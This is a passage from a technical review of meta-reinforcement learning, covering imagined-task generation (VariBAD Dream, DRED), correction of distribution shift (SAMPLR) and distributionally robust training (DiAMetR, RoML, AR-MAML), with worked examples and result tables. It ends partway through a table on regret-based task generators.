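Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the space of task parameters, and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on the dimension and the density. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the true density is, with 1 the smoothest. The volume appears because the proof bounds the largest error at any single point and multiplies that bound by the volume of the space.

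With 1,000 training tasks and $\alpha = 1$, the last factor is about 0.19 for $d = 1$ and 0.66 for $d = 10$. Reducing it to 0.19 in ten dimensions would take about ten billion tasks. Task descriptions can have far more than ten dimensions. If a description lists the probability of every transition and cost, a grid of 25 cells with five actions and two possible costs needs 3,375 numbers.

The bound's constants are also large, and $C_d$ is above 25 even in one dimension. For an angle between 0 and $\pi$ and 1,000 training tasks, the bound is more than 30 times the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing in that case. It is more useful as a guide to how regret should scale.

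The approach may still work because real families of tasks often vary in only a few ways. Rimon and colleagues extend their analysis to tasks that lie close to a flat, low-dimensional surface inside the full parameter space. They find this surface with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, then estimate the density on it and map the estimate back to the full space. The exponent then depends on the smaller dimension, but the bound gains a second term, proportional to the square of $T$, for the detail that PCA loses. PCA would still need two dimensions for goal positions on a half-circle, because the half-circle is curved, while a neural network could in principle learn to use one.

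An earlier bound for agents that learn directly from the training tasks, without a task model, shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$ regardless of the dimension $d$. But its constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$, and the bound requires every transition and cost to be possible in every task. Rimon and colleagues conclude that their approach is better when $d$ is small and $T$ is large. Both bounds assume that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

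### Filling in a half-circle

To test the idea with neural networks, Rimon and colleagues added it to variBAD and called the result VariBAD Dream. The agent isn't given the task parameters, so it uses the encoder's latent instead. At the end of an episode, when the encoder has the most information about the goal, the method stores the encoder's latest latent in a pool. It then fits a kernel density estimate to the pool and samples new latents from it, which the decoder turns into rewards for the imagined tasks.

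Training on imagined tasks starts only after 5,000 rounds of ordinary training, because tasks imagined earlier would carry little information. From then on, the method updates the density estimate every three rounds. With 20 training tasks, Rimon and colleagues used 12 real workers and 4 imaginary ones. With 30 tasks, the latents and the density estimate should be better, so they used 10 real workers and 6 imaginary ones.

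The robot had to find a goal somewhere on a half-circle. The original variBAD experiments drew new tasks throughout training, but Rimon and colleagues gave the agent a single batch of tasks at the start. They tested it on 50 other goals and ran each experiment 15 times.

| Training tasks | Effect of the imagined tasks on return |
|---|---|
| 10 | none; both versions failed to generalise |
| 20 | modest improvement |
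| 30 | modest improvement |
| 40 | none; variBAD was already close to optimal |

This pattern makes sense because ten goals are too few to reveal the shape of the arc, and forty leave little to fill in. The method therefore helps only for a fairly narrow range of numbers of goals, at least on this task.

Mixing did worse than density estimation with both 20 and 30 tasks, and about as well as using no imagined tasks. Rimon and colleagues suspect that the geometry is the reason. If the latent were the goal's position, the average of two goals at opposite ends of the arc would be at the centre of the circle. An average of many goals spread along the arc would usually be about two-thirds of the way from the centre to the arc. Real goals are all on the arc, so the robot would practise searching the wrong place. Density estimation, which puts a bell curve on each known goal, also places some goals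 off the arc, but most stay close to it.

The actual latent has five dimensions and need not be arranged like a map, so this is only a plausible explanation. It does fit the decoded rewards, since with 20 training tasks the density estimate gave more realistic and more varied reward maps than mixing did. The comparison used plain weighted averages and test goals from the training distribution, whereas Lee and Chung designed their method for goals outside that distribution.

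### DRED: generating levels from 512 examples

DRED (data-regularised environment design) applies the same idea to whole levels. Its autoencoder learns from the level parameters, so it generates the layout, while the simulator supplies the correct rewards and dynamics.

1. Before the agent starts training, the method fits a variational autoencoder to the 512 training levels.
2. During training, the method repeatedly picks pairs of these levels, encodes both, and interpolates between their latents. The decoder turns each result into a new level. DRED therefore also mixes known tasks, but only two at a time. Garcin and colleagues chose this over drawing latents from the usual Gaussian because the levels came out better.
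3. The agent attempts each new level without learning from it. The level can enter a buffer of training levels only if the agent solves it at least once. This removes impossible levels, such as those with no path to the goal. Over 70% of the interpolated levels had a path.
4. The agent trains on levels from the buffer, which also holds the original 512. It mostly replays those with a high value loss, meaning that the critic's predictions of return are far from the returns the agent gets.
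5. The share of training that can use generated levels rises steadily. At first, the agent trains only on the originals.

Value loss also determines which new levels the buffer keeps. A new level has to score higher than the lowest-scoring generated level already there.

Replay by value loss also discourages memorisation. The network generally has to recognise a level to predict its return almost perfectly, so a very low value loss is a sign of memorisation, and the agent spends less time on such levels. On Procgen, this method reduced the classifier's accuracy from 49% to 35% and raised test scores by 30% on average compared with sampling levels uniformly.

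The mixing rule for the buffer $\Lambda$ is

$$P_\Lambda = (1-\rho)\big[(1-\eta)P_S + \eta P_{S'}\big] + \rho P_R.$$

$P_S$ and $P_{S'}$ both sample levels by value loss, $P_S$ from the 512 original levels and $P_{S'}$ from all levels. $P_R$ favours original levels the agent has not replayed recently, and $\rho$ sets its share. The weight $\eta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Garcin and colleagues found that poor generated levels do the most damage early in training.

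### Measuring the shift that training adds

The generalisation gap can shrink without the agent getting much better at the test levels. In the Procgen game Miner, replay by value loss roughly halved the gap, from 3.3 points to 1.7. Most of that reduction came from a drop in the training score, from 12.6 to 11.3, while the test score barely changed. Replay had altered the mix of levels so much that the agent did worse on the original mix.

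Garcin and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the ShiftGap:

$$\text{ShiftGap}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \Lambda} P_\Lambda(i)\,V_i^\pi - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i^\pi.$$

The first term is the agent's average return on levels weighted by how often it trains on them. The second is its average return on the original levels, weighted equally. A large positive ShiftGap means that the agent has learned to solve its training mix rather than the original levels it was supposed to learn from.

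The damage is worst when the generated levels follow different rules. Garcin and colleagues call a level in-context if it belongs to the family the agent should master, and out-of-context if the simulator can produce it but it falls outside that family. They tested this in a gridworld where the agent must find a hidden goal but sees only two tiles to each side and four ahead. Moss is usually near the goal and lava is usually far from it, so a good agent heads for moss and avoids lava. Stepping on lava ends the episode with no reward.

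A generator that places tiles freely can put lava around the goal. Such levels are out-of-context and teach the agent to rely less on the clues it needs. They may also be harder, so a generator that looks for difficult levels might produce many of them.

### Results with moss and lava

Garcin and colleagues tested the agents on three sets of levels that follow the moss-and-lava rule:

- 2,048 held-out levels from the training distribution;
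- 448 edge cases with new layouts and only a half to a fifth as much moss, half of which also have two to five times as much lava;
- 216 large levels, each with nine times the area of a training level, which are hard even for people.

Two of the comparison methods use only the 512 original levels. One samples them uniformly, and the other, prioritised level replay (PLR), samples them according to value loss. Three others don't use the originals. Domain randomisation scatters tiles at random, RPLR replays the most useful of these random levels, and ACCEL makes small random edits to levels that were useful before. ACCEL-D is ACCEL with the 512 originals in its starting buffer. EL-DRED is DRED with ACCEL's random edits in place of the autoencoder.

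The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs, and the two gaps, measured in return on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Held-out | Edge cases | Large | Generalisation gap | ShiftGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 95 | 87 | 46 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| EL-DRED | 89 | 80 | 34 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| PLR | 79 | 45 | 10 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Even sampling | 77 | 40 | 13 | 0.25 | 0 |
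| ACCEL-D | 57 | 41 | 13 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Domain randomisation | 49 | 46 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | 36 | 31 | 6 | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| RPLR | 29 | 19 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

Uniform sampling and PLR solved nearly all the training levels, so their failures on other levels are largely due to memorisation. ACCEL had almost no generalisation gap because it did equally badly on the training and held-out levels. Its ShiftGap of 0.66 shows that it was learning something, but on a different kind of level.

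The three methods that ignore the original levels had little chance in this gridworld, which Garcin and colleagues designed to expose that weakness. Randomly scattered moss gives no information about where the goal is. DRED is more fairly compared with even sampling and PLR, which it beat by 16 to 18 percentage points on held-out levels and by more than 40 on edge cases. The edge cases were extremely unlikely under the training distribution, so the generated levels evidently helped beyond the distribution the autoencoder was meant to copy. However, moss and lava still meant the same thing in the edge cases.

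The ablations suggest that the autoencoder is not the main reason for DRED's success. EL-DRED has no learned model of the distribution, yet it solved 89% of the held-out levels. Its differences from DRED on the individual test sets were not statistically significant, although a pairwise comparison of runs favoured DRED on every set. ACCEL-D differs from EL-DRED only in keeping $\eta$ at 1 from the start, and it solved 57%. In this experiment, training mostly on real levels at first made a bigger difference than replacing random edits with a learned generator.

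Garcin and colleagues also measured the shift directly, by comparing how tile types are distributed by distance from the goal. On this measure, where 0 means no shift, DRED scored 0.11, EL-DRED 0.16 and ACCEL 0.38. PLR scored 0.29 even though it trains only on the original levels, because it replays some of them much more than others.

### Correcting the shift when the distribution is known

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) show in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that changing the mix of levels can mislead an agent when it has to act without knowing which kind of level it is in. For example, too much practice on icy roads teaches an agent to drive slowly everywhere if it can't tell which roads are icy. The extra practice does no harm if it can tell, because it can drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere.

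Their simplest example is a choice between two fruits at the end of a series of rooms. The apple is the right choice in 70% of levels and is worth 3 points when right. The banana is right in the other 30% and is worth 10. Always eating the apple earns 2.1 points on average and always eating the banana earns 3, so the agent should eat the banana. But if the apple is right in more than 10/13 of training levels, or about 77%, it becomes the better choice. PLR kept changing the proportions, and its agent did worst on the real mix. An agent trained on the real mix from the start did little better, because it rarely got through all the rooms. The solution here was to let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but draw the right fruit from the true distribution.

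That fix would not work well for ice, since an agent that trains on the true distribution gets little practice with it. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, trains the agent on icy tracks chosen by the curriculum but corrects what it learns from them. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's state and resamples the ice according to how common ice really is, given what has happened on the drive so far. The agent's action runs in this second simulator, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state. The agent therefore practices in the situations that ice leads to, but learns to act as though ice were as rare as it really is.

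Jiang and colleagues used a driving game where ice covers about 6% of the track on average. They trained agents on simple tracks and tested them on copies of Formula 1 circuits. The table gives the average return over ten runs. "True ice rate" means the curriculum controls everything except the ice.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | PLR | PLR, true ice rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
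| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did as well as the best alternative under realistic conditions and better when ice was common. It needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is usually available, and the true distribution of the hidden parameter, which Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating from samples if necessary. The DRED developers object in their blog post that the relevant parameter may be hard to isolate. In the moss-and-lava world, no single setting controls how moss relates to the goal. The relationship depends on the shortest path from each tile, which changes with every layout.

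### Generators that learn from robot data

DRED's generated levels were tested only in a gridworld, and a realistic simulator can have far more parameters. The blog post argues that the levels that matter occupy a small, structured part of the parameter space, which a generative model could learn from data. Rimon and colleagues make the same assumption when they reduce the dimension of the task space.

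Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, tried something similar with a wheeled robot that has to get through cluttered spaces. A variational autoencoder learns from a limited set of reference courses, and a teacher network picks latents that the autoencoder turns into new courses. With a fixed probability, the robot practises on a reference course instead. It succeeded on 81.9% of held-out courses, compared with 76.2% when it trained only on reference courses and 76.4% when it trained only on generated ones. The combination seems to work better than either source alone, but there were only three runs per method, and success rates varied by 2.5 to 5 points between runs. The reference courses stand in for the real world, but a computer program generated them too. The robot also ran a physical course, with occasional failures.

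*GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, also alternates between reference and generated tasks. It reports success rates 6.8% higher than the best existing method's for wheeled navigation and 6.1% higher for a four-legged robot in confined spaces.

*ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025) generates terrain for off-road driving with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. It adds noise to several known terrains, averages the noisy versions and uses the model to remove the noise from the result. Averaging two hilly landscapes might produce a bland slope, but the noise removal should make it look more like natural terrain. More noise produces more unusual terrain, and the method adds more when the training set lacks variety.

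ADEPT gives more weight in the average to terrains on which the robot succeeds at close to a chosen rate, so training concentrates on terrain of suitable difficulty instead of keeping the original proportions. In 30 simulated environments, the robot reached its destination 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a robot trained on a selection of natural terrains and 43% for one trained on terrain from a hand-designed generator. Yu and colleagues then sent a real robot on three drives of about 1.3 kilometres each, and had to intervene in one of them for a sharp turn at a road crossing. They tested no other method on these drives, so the results show that the policy can work outdoors but not that it works better than the alternatives.

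Other work starts from real data without estimating how often each variation occurs. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) uses an image model to change the background, tablecloth and lighting in pictures of real scenes, then generates robot training data from the edited pictures. In unfamiliar settings, two robot policies trained only on the real data succeeded 7.1% and 16.4% of the time, while policies trained with the generated data still performed well. The developers chose which features to vary, as engineers do in domain randomisation.

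## Training against the worst task distribution near the training one

Drawing more tasks from the training distribution helps only if the test tasks come from it too. Ajay and colleagues assume that the test tasks come from a different distribution, which is fixed but unknown, and that its distance from the training distribution is also unknown. Their method, DiAMetR, trains a separate meta-policy for the worst task distribution at each of several distances from the training one, then chooses among these policies once it has some experience of the new tasks.

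### Uncertainty sets

Researchers call this kind of preparation distributional robustness. It comes from optimisation and supervised learning, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as a natural way to deal with the gap between a simulator and the real world. The designer picks a measure of distance $D$ between task distributions and a limit $\epsilon$. All the distributions within that limit of the training distribution form the uncertainty set. The agent then looks for the meta-policy with the lowest regret under the worst distribution in the set:

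$$\min_{\pi_{\text{meta}}}\;\max_{q\,:\,D(p_{\text{train}}\|q)\,\le\,\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\big[\text{Regret}(\pi_{\text{meta}}, M)\big].$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0, the set contains only the training distribution, and the method is ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. A larger $\epsilon$ allows more probability on tasks the agent does badly at, so the agent has to become reasonably good at more tasks.

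Training for robustness tends to make an ordinary agent cautious everywhere, because it can't tell which conditions it is facing. Ajay and colleagues point out that a meta-policy can find out which task it is in, so robustness makes it search more widely instead. This wider search takes longer when the goal is in a familiar place.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar trade-off. According to *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025), a small fixed $\epsilon$ gives good performance in normal conditions but little robustness, while a large one can make training unstable and the policy too conservative. Its method adjusts $\epsilon$ during training based on the agent's progress. DiAMetR instead keeps a policy for each level of $\epsilon$ and chooses among them at test time.

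### How often to look in unlikely places

Ajay and colleagues analyse the trade-off in a simple search problem. The goal is in one of several places. In each episode the robot tries place $g$ with probability $\pi(g)$ and earns a reward only if the goal is there. Once it has found the goal, it goes back there every time. Finding a goal at $g$ takes $1/\pi(g)$ episodes on average. The analysis uses this number as the regret, so its figures are not comparable with regret measured in reward.

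If the goal is at $g$ with probability $q(g)$, the expected regret is $\sum_g q(g)/\pi(g)$. Adding a little probability to $\pi(g)$ lowers this sum at the rate $q(g)/\pi(g)^2$. For the best policy, the rate has to be the same everywhere, since otherwise the robot could gain by moving some probability from one place to another. This gives

$$\pi(g) = \frac{\sqrt{q(g)}}{\sum_{g'}\sqrt{q(g')}}, \qquad \text{with expected regret } \Big(\sum_g \sqrt{q(g)}\Big)^2.$$

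The best explorer therefore visits each place in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. It visits unlikely places more often than it would in direct proportion to their probability, because neglecting them makes the search very long when the goal is in one of them. Visiting places in direct proportion to their probability would do no better than visiting them all equally, since the expected regret in both cases is the number of places.

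Suppose there are 100 possible goals. Fifty common goals account for 98% of the training tasks, and 50 rare ones account for the other 2%. Each common goal is 49 times as likely as each rare one, so the best explorer visits it seven times as often. It needs about 57 episodes to find a common goal and 400 to find a rare one, for an average of 64 across the training tasks.

If 20% of the test tasks have rare goals, the same explorer's expected regret rises to 125.7. An explorer designed for the new mix would visit each common goal only twice as often as each rare one. It would need 75 episodes for a common goal and 150 for a rare one, or 90 on average. The table also includes an explorer that visits all the places equally often.

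| Explorer | Share of visits to rare goals | Regret, 2% rare (training) | Regret, 20% rare | Regret, 50% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the training mix | 12.5% | 64 | 125.7 | 228.6 |
| Best for 20% rare | 33.3% | 76.5 | 90 | 112.5 |
| Equal visits | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The analysis measures distance by total variation, which is half the L1 error. Moving 18% of the tasks from common goals to rare ones is a shift of 0.18. No shift of that size is worse for the explorer in the second row, because rare goals take it the longest to find. That explorer is therefore the robust one for $\epsilon = 0.18$.

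Too little robustness adds 35.7 episodes in this example (125.7 instead of 90), and too much adds 12.5 (76.5 instead of 64). The robust explorer needs fewer episodes once more than one test task in 15 has a rare goal.

The general result has the same form. Let $r_1$ be the share of rare tasks in the worst distribution at the true level of shift, and $r_2$ the share at the level the policy trained for. With $N_0$ common and $N_1$ rare goals, the policy's excess regret over the matched one is

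$$\Big(c + \frac{1}{c} - 2\Big)\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)\,N_0 N_1}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{1/r_2 - 1}{1/r_1 - 1}}.$$

The first factor depends only on the size of the mismatch and is the same in both directions. In the example, $c$ is 3.5 for the explorer with too little robustness and 1/3.5 for the one with too much, so the first factor is 1.79 for both. The second factor is 20 when a fifth of the tasks are rare and 7 when only 2% are, so the products are 35.7 and 12.5.

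When both shares are small, $c$ is roughly $\sqrt{r_1/r_2}$, so the ratio between the two levels matters more than the difference. With a series of policies at closely spaced levels, one is likely to be near the right level. If the training tasks include no rare goals, the non-robust explorer never visits the places where those goals would be, and its regret is infinite if a test task has its goal there. Training for robustness doesn't help if all goals are equally likely in training.

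However, the analysis assumes a robot without memory, which picks places at random and may keep returning to ones it has already found empty. A robot with memory would check the common places first and then the rare ones. This order is best both for the training mix, where it takes 26.5 episodes on average, and when 20% of the goals are rare, where it takes 35.5, so there is no trade-off between the two. Real meta-policies do have memory, so the case for robustness rests more on Lee and Chung's finding that an agent that has rarely had to continue past the familiar places doesn't learn how to.

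### How DiAMetR trains its policies

For out-of-support shifts, training goes as follows.

1. **Train a base policy.** A version of RL² that reuses stored experience trains on the real tasks. This is the policy for $\epsilon = 0$. All its experience goes into a store called the replay buffer.
2. **Fit the task model.** The encoder and decoder learn from trajectories in the buffer. From then on, a unit Gaussian over the task latent stands for the training distribution.
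3. **Start a new policy and an adversary.** For the next value of $\epsilon$, the method creates a fresh meta-policy and a second Gaussian, $q_\phi(z)$, whose mean and spread $\phi$ can change. This Gaussian is the adversary.
4. **Practise on the adversary's tasks.** The method draws latents from $q_\phi$, and the decoder turns them into rewards or dynamics. The meta-policy updates its weights to raise its return on these imagined tasks.
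5. **Move the adversary.** The method changes $\phi$ so that latents on which the policy earned little become more likely.
6. **Enforce the limit.** It adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$, which sets how heavily the adversary pays for moving away from the training distribution.
7. **Repeat.** Steps 4 to 6 alternate until the policy has finished training, and then the method goes back to step 3 with a larger $\epsilon$.

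In step 5, the adversary minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi}\big[\text{return of } \pi_{\text{meta}} \text{ on task } z\big] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{train}}(z)\,\|\,q_\phi(z)\big).$$

The simulator gives no formula for how the return depends on $\phi$, so the adversary also learns by trial and error. It tries some latents, observes the returns, and shifts its Gaussian toward those with low returns. It trains for three rounds of 100 trajectories for each round of meta-policy training.

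The multiplier changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{train}}\|q_\phi) - \epsilon\big]\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. While the adversary is beyond the limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising until lowering the policy's return is no longer worth the penalty. When the adversary is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls, possibly to zero, and the adversary can move further out. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance would be simpler, but the designer wouldn't know what distance it led to.

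Ajay and colleagues used nine values of $\epsilon$, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Equal steps don't fit well with their analysis, in which ratios matter, because 0.2 is twice 0.1 but 0.8 is only 14% more than 0.7. But the analysis measures distance differently, so it can't be used to choose the exact spacing.

For in-support shifts, the adversary assigns a weight $w_i$ to each of 200 real training tasks, and the weighted distribution is

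$$q(M_i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{train}}\|q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1/n}{q(M_i)}.$$

The agent still draws the $n$ tasks evenly, but the return on each one counts in proportion to its weight. The nine limits here run from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05. If the agent does badly on 20 of the 200 tasks, the adversary can raise their share of the weight from 10% to about 22% with a limit of 0.05, and to about 52% with a limit of 0.4. It can never drop a task altogether, because the divergence becomes infinite when any weight reaches zero.

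The stated objective is based on regret, but during training the adversary lowers the return instead. This is equivalent to raising regret only if the best achievable return is the same for every task. A goal that no robot could reach would cause no regret, since even the best policy would get nothing, but it would be an ideal choice for this adversary. To keep the imagined tasks solvable, DiAMetR depends on the KL limit and on structure that Ajay and colleagues built into the task model by hand.

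### Choosing a policy at test time

At test time the agent has nine meta-policies and doesn't know which one suits the new tasks. Ajay and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, which they solve without changing any network weights. Each trial runs one policy on one task from the test distribution for a whole meta-episode, which in most environments is two episodes, and the policy is scored by its average return. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, picks a policy more often the better it seems to be, while still trying the others, and settles on the best one in the long run.

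DiAMetR has 250 meta-episodes to choose a policy for the test distribution. Each one uses a new task, so the choice depends on how well a policy suits the distribution, not on where any one goal is. The chosen policy should then solve any further task from the same distribution within a single meta-episode. This only makes sense if the distribution doesn't change, as Ajay and colleagues assume.

Thompson sampling treats the policies as unrelated, even though their $\epsilon$ values put them in order. Ajay and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy method, which uses that order. It runs 25 meta-episodes, keeps the ten with the highest returns, fits a bell curve to their $\epsilon$ values, and draws the next 25 values from that curve. After ten rounds, it did about as well as Thompson sampling.

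### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments used four simulated environments, with four training runs each. Two are the ant and wind tasks described earlier. In the third, a robot with a gripper has to locate an object, and in the fourth, a robot arm has to push a block to an unknown target. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so a robot gets no reward for being close. The table shows the ranges for out-of-support shifts.

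| Environment | What varies | Training range | Farthest test range | Steps used to choose a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | goal distance | 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.7 | 100,000 |
| Wind | wind speed | 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 6,250 |
| Object localisation | object distance | 0 to 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.2 | 25,000 |
| Block push | target distance | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 30,000 |

The tests use narrow bands of increasing goal distance. After a test on the training range, the ant faces goals at distances of 0.5 to 0.55, then 0.55 to 0.6, and so on up to 0.7, which is 40% beyond its training limit. For the object and the block, the farthest goals are up to twice as far as any in training. The in-support tests use nearly the same bands, with exponential training distributions.

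Ajay and colleagues compared DiAMetR with RL², variBAD and HyperX, a method that rewards the agent during training for visiting unfamiliar states. DiAMetR matched or outperformed all three on the training distribution and outperformed them under both kinds of shift. As the test tasks moved further from the training distribution, its returns fell much more slowly than the others'. The pattern was the same for two other robots, a moving point and a wheeled vehicle.

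HyperX also explores more widely during training, but it still failed on the shifted tasks. Ajay and colleagues explain that it visits new states only to do better on the training tasks and never finds rewards there, so it doesn't learn to search them. DiAMetR's imagined tasks include rewards outside the training range. When Ajay and colleagues decoded 10,000 latents from the adversary's distribution for the ant, more of the goals lay outside the training circle as $\epsilon$ increased from 0.1 to 0.8.

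DiAMetR uses 250 meta-episodes from the test distribution, so the other methods were given the same number for fine-tuning. This amounted to ten rounds of training, compared with 1,500 originally, and hardly changed their performance. The result suggests that scarce test data are better used to choose among policies prepared in advance than to train further. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of imagined tasks from that of extra training, because DiAMetR trains nine policies and the other methods train only one each.

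On the point robot, Ajay and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, on five of the shifted tasks. It needed more than a million steps to solve them, even after pre-training on the original tasks. DiAMetR used 30,000 steps to choose a policy, which could then solve a new task after one exploratory episode of 60 steps.

### One level of robustness or several

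To test whether the range of levels matters, Ajay and colleagues compared the full method with two versions that skip the selection. One always uses a policy from the middle of the range, and the other a very robust one. Choosing the policy at test time worked better than either. The very robust policy did poorly when the shift was small, as the analysis predicts, because it spent time searching places where the goal never was.

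Ajay and colleagues also tested a version of the ant task with dense rewards, where the reward at every step was the negative of the ant's distance from the goal. They tested only in-support shifts in this version. DiAMetR still beat the other methods, but by less than with sparse rewards, and the single middle policy did as well as the full method to within the error bars. Dense rewards let the ant tell whether it is getting closer to the goal, so a policy prepared for the wrong distance loses less. The evidence for using several levels of robustness therefore comes mostly from tasks where the robot gets no feedback until it succeeds.

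### Rings and discs

Larger uncertainty sets contain the smaller ones, so the more robust policies in DiAMetR train on familiar tasks as well as distant ones. The training on familiar tasks is wasted if all the test goals are distant. Ajay and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which each policy specialises. The adversary must stay beyond the previous policy's limit but within the current one's, and the method rejects any latent that the previous adversary already made likely. Each policy then covers little more than a ring of new goals around the old ones.

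They tested both versions on the point robot, with training goals at distances of 0 to 0.5.

| Test goals | Best method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rings: 0.5 to 0.55, 0.55 to 0.6, and so on up to 0.7 | specialised policies | success rate near 100% in every ring |
| Discs: 0 to 0.55, 0 to 0.6, and so on up to 0.7 | standard DiAMetR | specialised policies did no better than RL² |

On discs, the specialised version mostly used the base policy. Even in the largest disc, about 71% of the goals are within the training range, and a policy that searches only an outer ring would miss them. The base policy finds those goals but not the rest. Standard DiAMetR includes policies that cover both areas, partly because the KL limit penalises an adversary heavily for leaving out training tasks.

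Standard DiAMetR did well in the main experiments even though they used rings, which are not the kind of shift that suits it best. But the ring-and-disc result shows that the method still requires some guessing about the test tasks. It can learn the size of the shift from experience, but the designer has to decide in advance whether the new tasks will replace the old ones or add to them.

### What the extra policies cost

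Each of the ant's meta-policies trains for about 15 million steps, so nine take about 137 million. Ajay and colleagues train them in parallel and say that the main extra requirement is memory. They argue that the extra training is worthwhile over many deployments, since the same set of policies can serve for different shifts without retraining.

The number of meta-episodes needed to choose a policy at test time is harder to reduce. With more policies, one is more likely to be close to the right level, but finding it takes more meta-episodes. For the ant, 250 meta-episodes come to 100,000 steps, during which it often runs a policy that doesn't suit the tasks. That's easy in a simulator, but a real robot would need hundreds of tasks from the new distribution and would have to be able to fail at many of them without doing damage.

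### Other ways to prepare for the worst

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* lists DiAMetR among earlier robust methods, but it creates its own imagined tasks by blending latents, without an adversary. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) also cites DiAMetR, but it prepares the agent for the worst part of the training distribution instead of the worst distribution near it. It measures performance by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the agent's average return on the fraction $\alpha$ of tasks where it does worst. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the return on the single worst task.

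Greenberg and colleagues argue that the single worst task is a poor training target. Optimizing for it neglects every other task, and some tasks end badly whatever the agent does, such as a medical case in which no treatment can save the patient.

CVaR equals the average return under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which contains every distribution that makes no task more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as in training. In the search example, the worst tenth of the training tasks would consist of the 2% with rare goals and another 8% with common ones. Rare goals make up a fifth of that tenth, so optimising CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ produces the explorer in the second row of the table. But CVaR does not prepare an agent for out-of-support shifts, because a task with zero probability in training still has zero probability after multiplication by ten.

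The direct way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of tasks and learn only from the worst ones. *Fast and Robust* (2025) points out that this means evaluating the tasks exactly before selecting from them, then leaving most of the data unused. Greenberg and colleagues' method, RoML, instead learns which tasks are hard and draws them more often, which can make learning up to $1/\alpha$ times as data-efficient. Both methods improved returns on the worst tasks in navigation experiments. In harder simulated control tasks, the direct method failed to learn, while RoML still made returns more robust. RoML also raised the average return in some experiments. The user has to choose $\alpha$ before training, the same difficulty that DiAMetR's selection step is meant to remove.

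*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) uses an adversary with a KL penalty, much like DiAMetR's. This adversary works directly on known task parameters, such as the position of a goal, so it needs no learned latent. It reshapes the distribution with a normalising flow, a network that can produce more complicated distributions than a single Gaussian. The multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed, and the method trains one model at one level of robustness. The version applied to MAML is called AR-MAML.

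Most of the experiments are in supervised learning. In one, a model has to work out a sine wave of unknown amplitude and phase from five points. The table shows the error on tasks from the original distribution, averaged over five runs.

| Method | What it trains for | Average error | Error on the worst half of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | the average task | 0.499 | 0.858 |
| TR-MAML | the single worst task | 0.539 | 0.868 |
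| DR-MAML | the worst fraction of tasks | 0.479 | 0.793 |
| AR-MAML | the worst nearby distribution | 0.459 | 0.782 |

Training for the single worst task slightly increased the error even on the worst half of tasks, which supports Greenberg and colleagues' objection. AR-MAML had the lowest error on both measures, so in this experiment its robustness didn't worsen performance on the original tasks. In two other experiments, on predicting the motion of simple mechanical systems, TR-MAML had a higher average error than MAML on the pendulum but a lower one on the acrobot, a double pendulum. Wang and colleagues report similar advantages for AR-MAML in reinforcement learning, with a point robot and an ant that have to reach different positions. Some of the reported gains come from tests on tasks that AR-MAML's own adversary generated, which favours AR-MAML because it trained on them.

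Without a limit ($\lambda = 0$), the adversary concentrated on narrow diagonal regions of the task space, and the learner then failed badly on the original tasks. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the adversary spread out more.

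## Letting an adversary or a regret score choose the tasks

DiAMetR's adversary can move only a set distance from the training tasks. Other generators have no such limit and search a whole space of possible tasks for those that expose the learner's weaknesses. Each of these generators tries to raise a score, and whether its tasks stay sensible depends mainly on how that score is defined.

### Why low return is a poor guide

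The simplest score rewards the generator more when the agent's return is lower. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had an adversary with this reward lay out mazes, and it produced mazes with no path to the goal.

Suppose a generator can propose two mazes. One is long and winding, and the other has a wall all the way around the goal.

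| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
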